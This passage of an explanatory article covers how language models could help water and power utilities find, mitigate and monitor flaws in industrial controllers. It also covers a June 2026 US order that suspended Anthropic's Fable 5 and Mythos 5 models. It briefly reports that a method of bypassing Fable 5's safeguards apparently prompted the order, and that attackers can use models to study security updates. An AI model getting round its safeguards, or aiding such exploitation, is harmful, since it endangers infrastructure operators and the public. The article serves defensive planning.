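Finding more flaws can also leave a plant with more known flaws waiting for repair. The average number waiting equals the number published each year multiplied by the average wait in years. If the manufacturer publishes four a year and the average wait is six months, the pump station will have an average of two known, unrepaired flaws. If models raise the number published to 40 a year and the wait stays the same, the average will be 20. A single update may fix them all, so the engineer's work needn't increase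 tenfold. But experts told Alspach that attackers can use a model to examine an update for clues about the flaw it repairs, and the plant remains exposed until it can install the update at the next shutdown.

Defenders still have good reason to look for flaws. The 20 flaws were already in the PLC, and an attacker with a similar model might have found them first. Once the flaws are known, new PLCs can also be built without them. But equipment already in operation benefits much more slowly, if at all.

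Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents local electricity utilities, told S&P Global that if the industry uses AI to find flaws, industry and government must be ready to fix them "in the same time frame". That is ambitious but possible for office software. A PLC that stops only once a year can't be patched that quickly, so operators would have to protect it in other ways.

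### Protection that doesn't wait for a shutdown

A compensating control is a measure that makes a flaw harder to exploit without repairing it. At the pump station, this could be a firewall rule that lets only the control centre's computers communicate with the PLC. An attacker elsewhere on the network then couldn't reach the flaw.

Manufacturers often don't tell their customers how to protect a system without patching it. Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, examined the nearly 1,400 flaws on CISA's list of those known to have been exploited. They estimated that 65% could occur in software found at industrial sites, mostly general products such as Windows rather than control equipment. Only 13% of all the listed flaws came with specific instructions that an operator could follow instead of patching.

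To fill the gap, the team then derived 252 alternative measures for 198 of the flaws that mattered to OT, using descriptions of each flaw and the attacks that used it. The most common measure was separating parts of the network. The researchers rated the measures' expected effectiveness themselves, and say the next step is to test them on representative equipment in a laboratory.

Work like this suits language models because it consists largely of reading technical descriptions and matching them to known defences. Huff and colleagues used GPT-4o for a simpler part of their study, sorting the affected products into categories. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, which sells such services, told Alspach that a critical system might have only 12 units worldwide, too few for anyone to develop a security product for them. He thinks AI agents now make it practical to design protection for those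 12. This could matter a lot to plants with rare old equipment, but he gave no example of a plant where it had worked.

Models can also help a utility inventory its equipment. A model can use purchase records, old drawings, contractors' notes and PLC programs to compile a list much faster than an employee with other duties. With a good list, the utility could match a new advisory to its equipment within hours. This would be especially useful because 74% of the entries that Huff and colleagues examined had advisories on ordinary web pages, which conventional software can't easily read and compare. But a PLC that appears in no record won't appear in the model's list, so staff still have to inspect the equipment cabinets.

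Monitoring is another job that doesn't require a shutdown. Power Magazine reports that Amazon's cloud business cut the time its engineers spend analysing security logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes. That figure comes from a vendor that is an IT company, and plants are harder to monitor. Solsona Zea and colleagues say that a monitoring system needs weeks to learn what is normal at one site, and that settings that work for a batch of medicine will cause false alarms at a waterworks. They also warn that automatically cutting off a suspicious controller could stop a production line or shut down a reactor, so a model that only explains alerts is a safer start.

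Compensating controls can also disrupt operations. The new firewall rule at the pump station would block the contractor who logs in from home to restart the pump at night. A model that had seen only the network diagram might recommend the rule without accounting for this, but the operator who phones the contractor would spot the problem immediately. Huff and colleagues propose scoring each measure for both its risk of disrupting operations and its effect on security. Such a score would make the operator's knowledge a formal part of the decision.

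### Utilities with nobody to use the help

Small utilities have the most to gain from language models but are the least able to use them. Utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people make up more than 90% of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports that rural utilities usually have no security experts on staff and are severely short of money.

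Credit for using a model doesn't solve this. If OpenAI divided its whole $1 billion equally among the 50,000 community water systems, each would get $20,000, but they have to share it with banks, local governments and others. A town could run many searches for $20,000, but it couldn't use the credit to pay a technician to act on the results. The training in OpenAI's offer may help, but Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* points out that many organisations also need more staff who understand the physical systems they protect.

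Anthropic has a smaller programme for state and local governments, worth up to $15 million in credits. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, so the money would cover 150 full awards. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that the programme covers Anthropic's publicly available models but not Mythos. That may not matter much to a small utility, which has little source code of its own to search and can use a publicly available model to read a network diagram or help write an inventory.

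The Water Watch Center, a joint effort of the National Rural Water Association and a group of volunteer security experts called DEF CON Franklin, pays companies to monitor small utilities' networks at no charge to the utilities. By 20 November it was helping utilities in 26 states, though that could be as few as 26 utilities. The design suits small utilities because they don't need to choose a model, write prompts or check hundreds of reported flaws. Somebody else watches the network and calls when there is a problem. The monitoring companies can use language models themselves if that saves time.

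In testimony to the US House of Representatives in May, Nicole Tisdale compared threat warnings to a fire alarm and said that government also has to send the fire engine. By that standard, the Watch Center and the repair work in Texas look more useful to a town with four water employees than access to a stronger model. Their main weakness is that experts who visit in person can help only a limited number of towns, and the 7,400 water systems in Texas alone would take them years.

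### When Mythos 5 went offline

Operators who do adopt a leading model depend on the company that runs it and on that company's government. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order and the expansion of Glasswing, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

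Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, confirms the shutdown and reports that the Commerce Department had used export controls. Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern. It believed a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the order, but considered the method too minor to justify withdrawing the model.

Some infrastructure organisations regained access before other customers. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to a statement reproduced in Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, puts the number at more than 100. Four days later, in a notice quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic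 announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company was then still working with the government on wider access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing members.

The selected US organisations therefore had no access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and others waited longer. Anthropic said the suspension did not affect its other models, so Glasswing members who still used the older Mythos Preview should have been able to keep using it. No utility appears to have publicly reported harm from the suspension.

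The harm from an interruption like this depends on what the model is used for. A manufacturer searching its code for old flaws loses little by pausing for two weeks. A control room that has come to rely on a model to sort its security alerts can't leave them unread that long, and may no longer have enough people who can sort them by hand. Foreign operators face an additional risk, because the order was directed at foreign nationals and the first organisations to regain access were American. A European water company could lose its model because of a US government decision unrelated to the water sector.

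A second supplier would help a utility that lost access to its model, unless a government restricted both suppliers. An open-weight model on the utility's own computers would be harder to switch off, and it might be good enough for summarising alerts or keeping an inventory. But somebody would have to maintain it, so it is more realistic for a large grid company than for a town.

A cheaper precaution is for a utility to use models mainly to help prepare material it can still use when they go offline, such as a list of its PLCs, firewall rules and instructions for running the pumps by hand. Staff should check this material and store copies on site, including a printed one, because an attack could also take the utility's computers offline.
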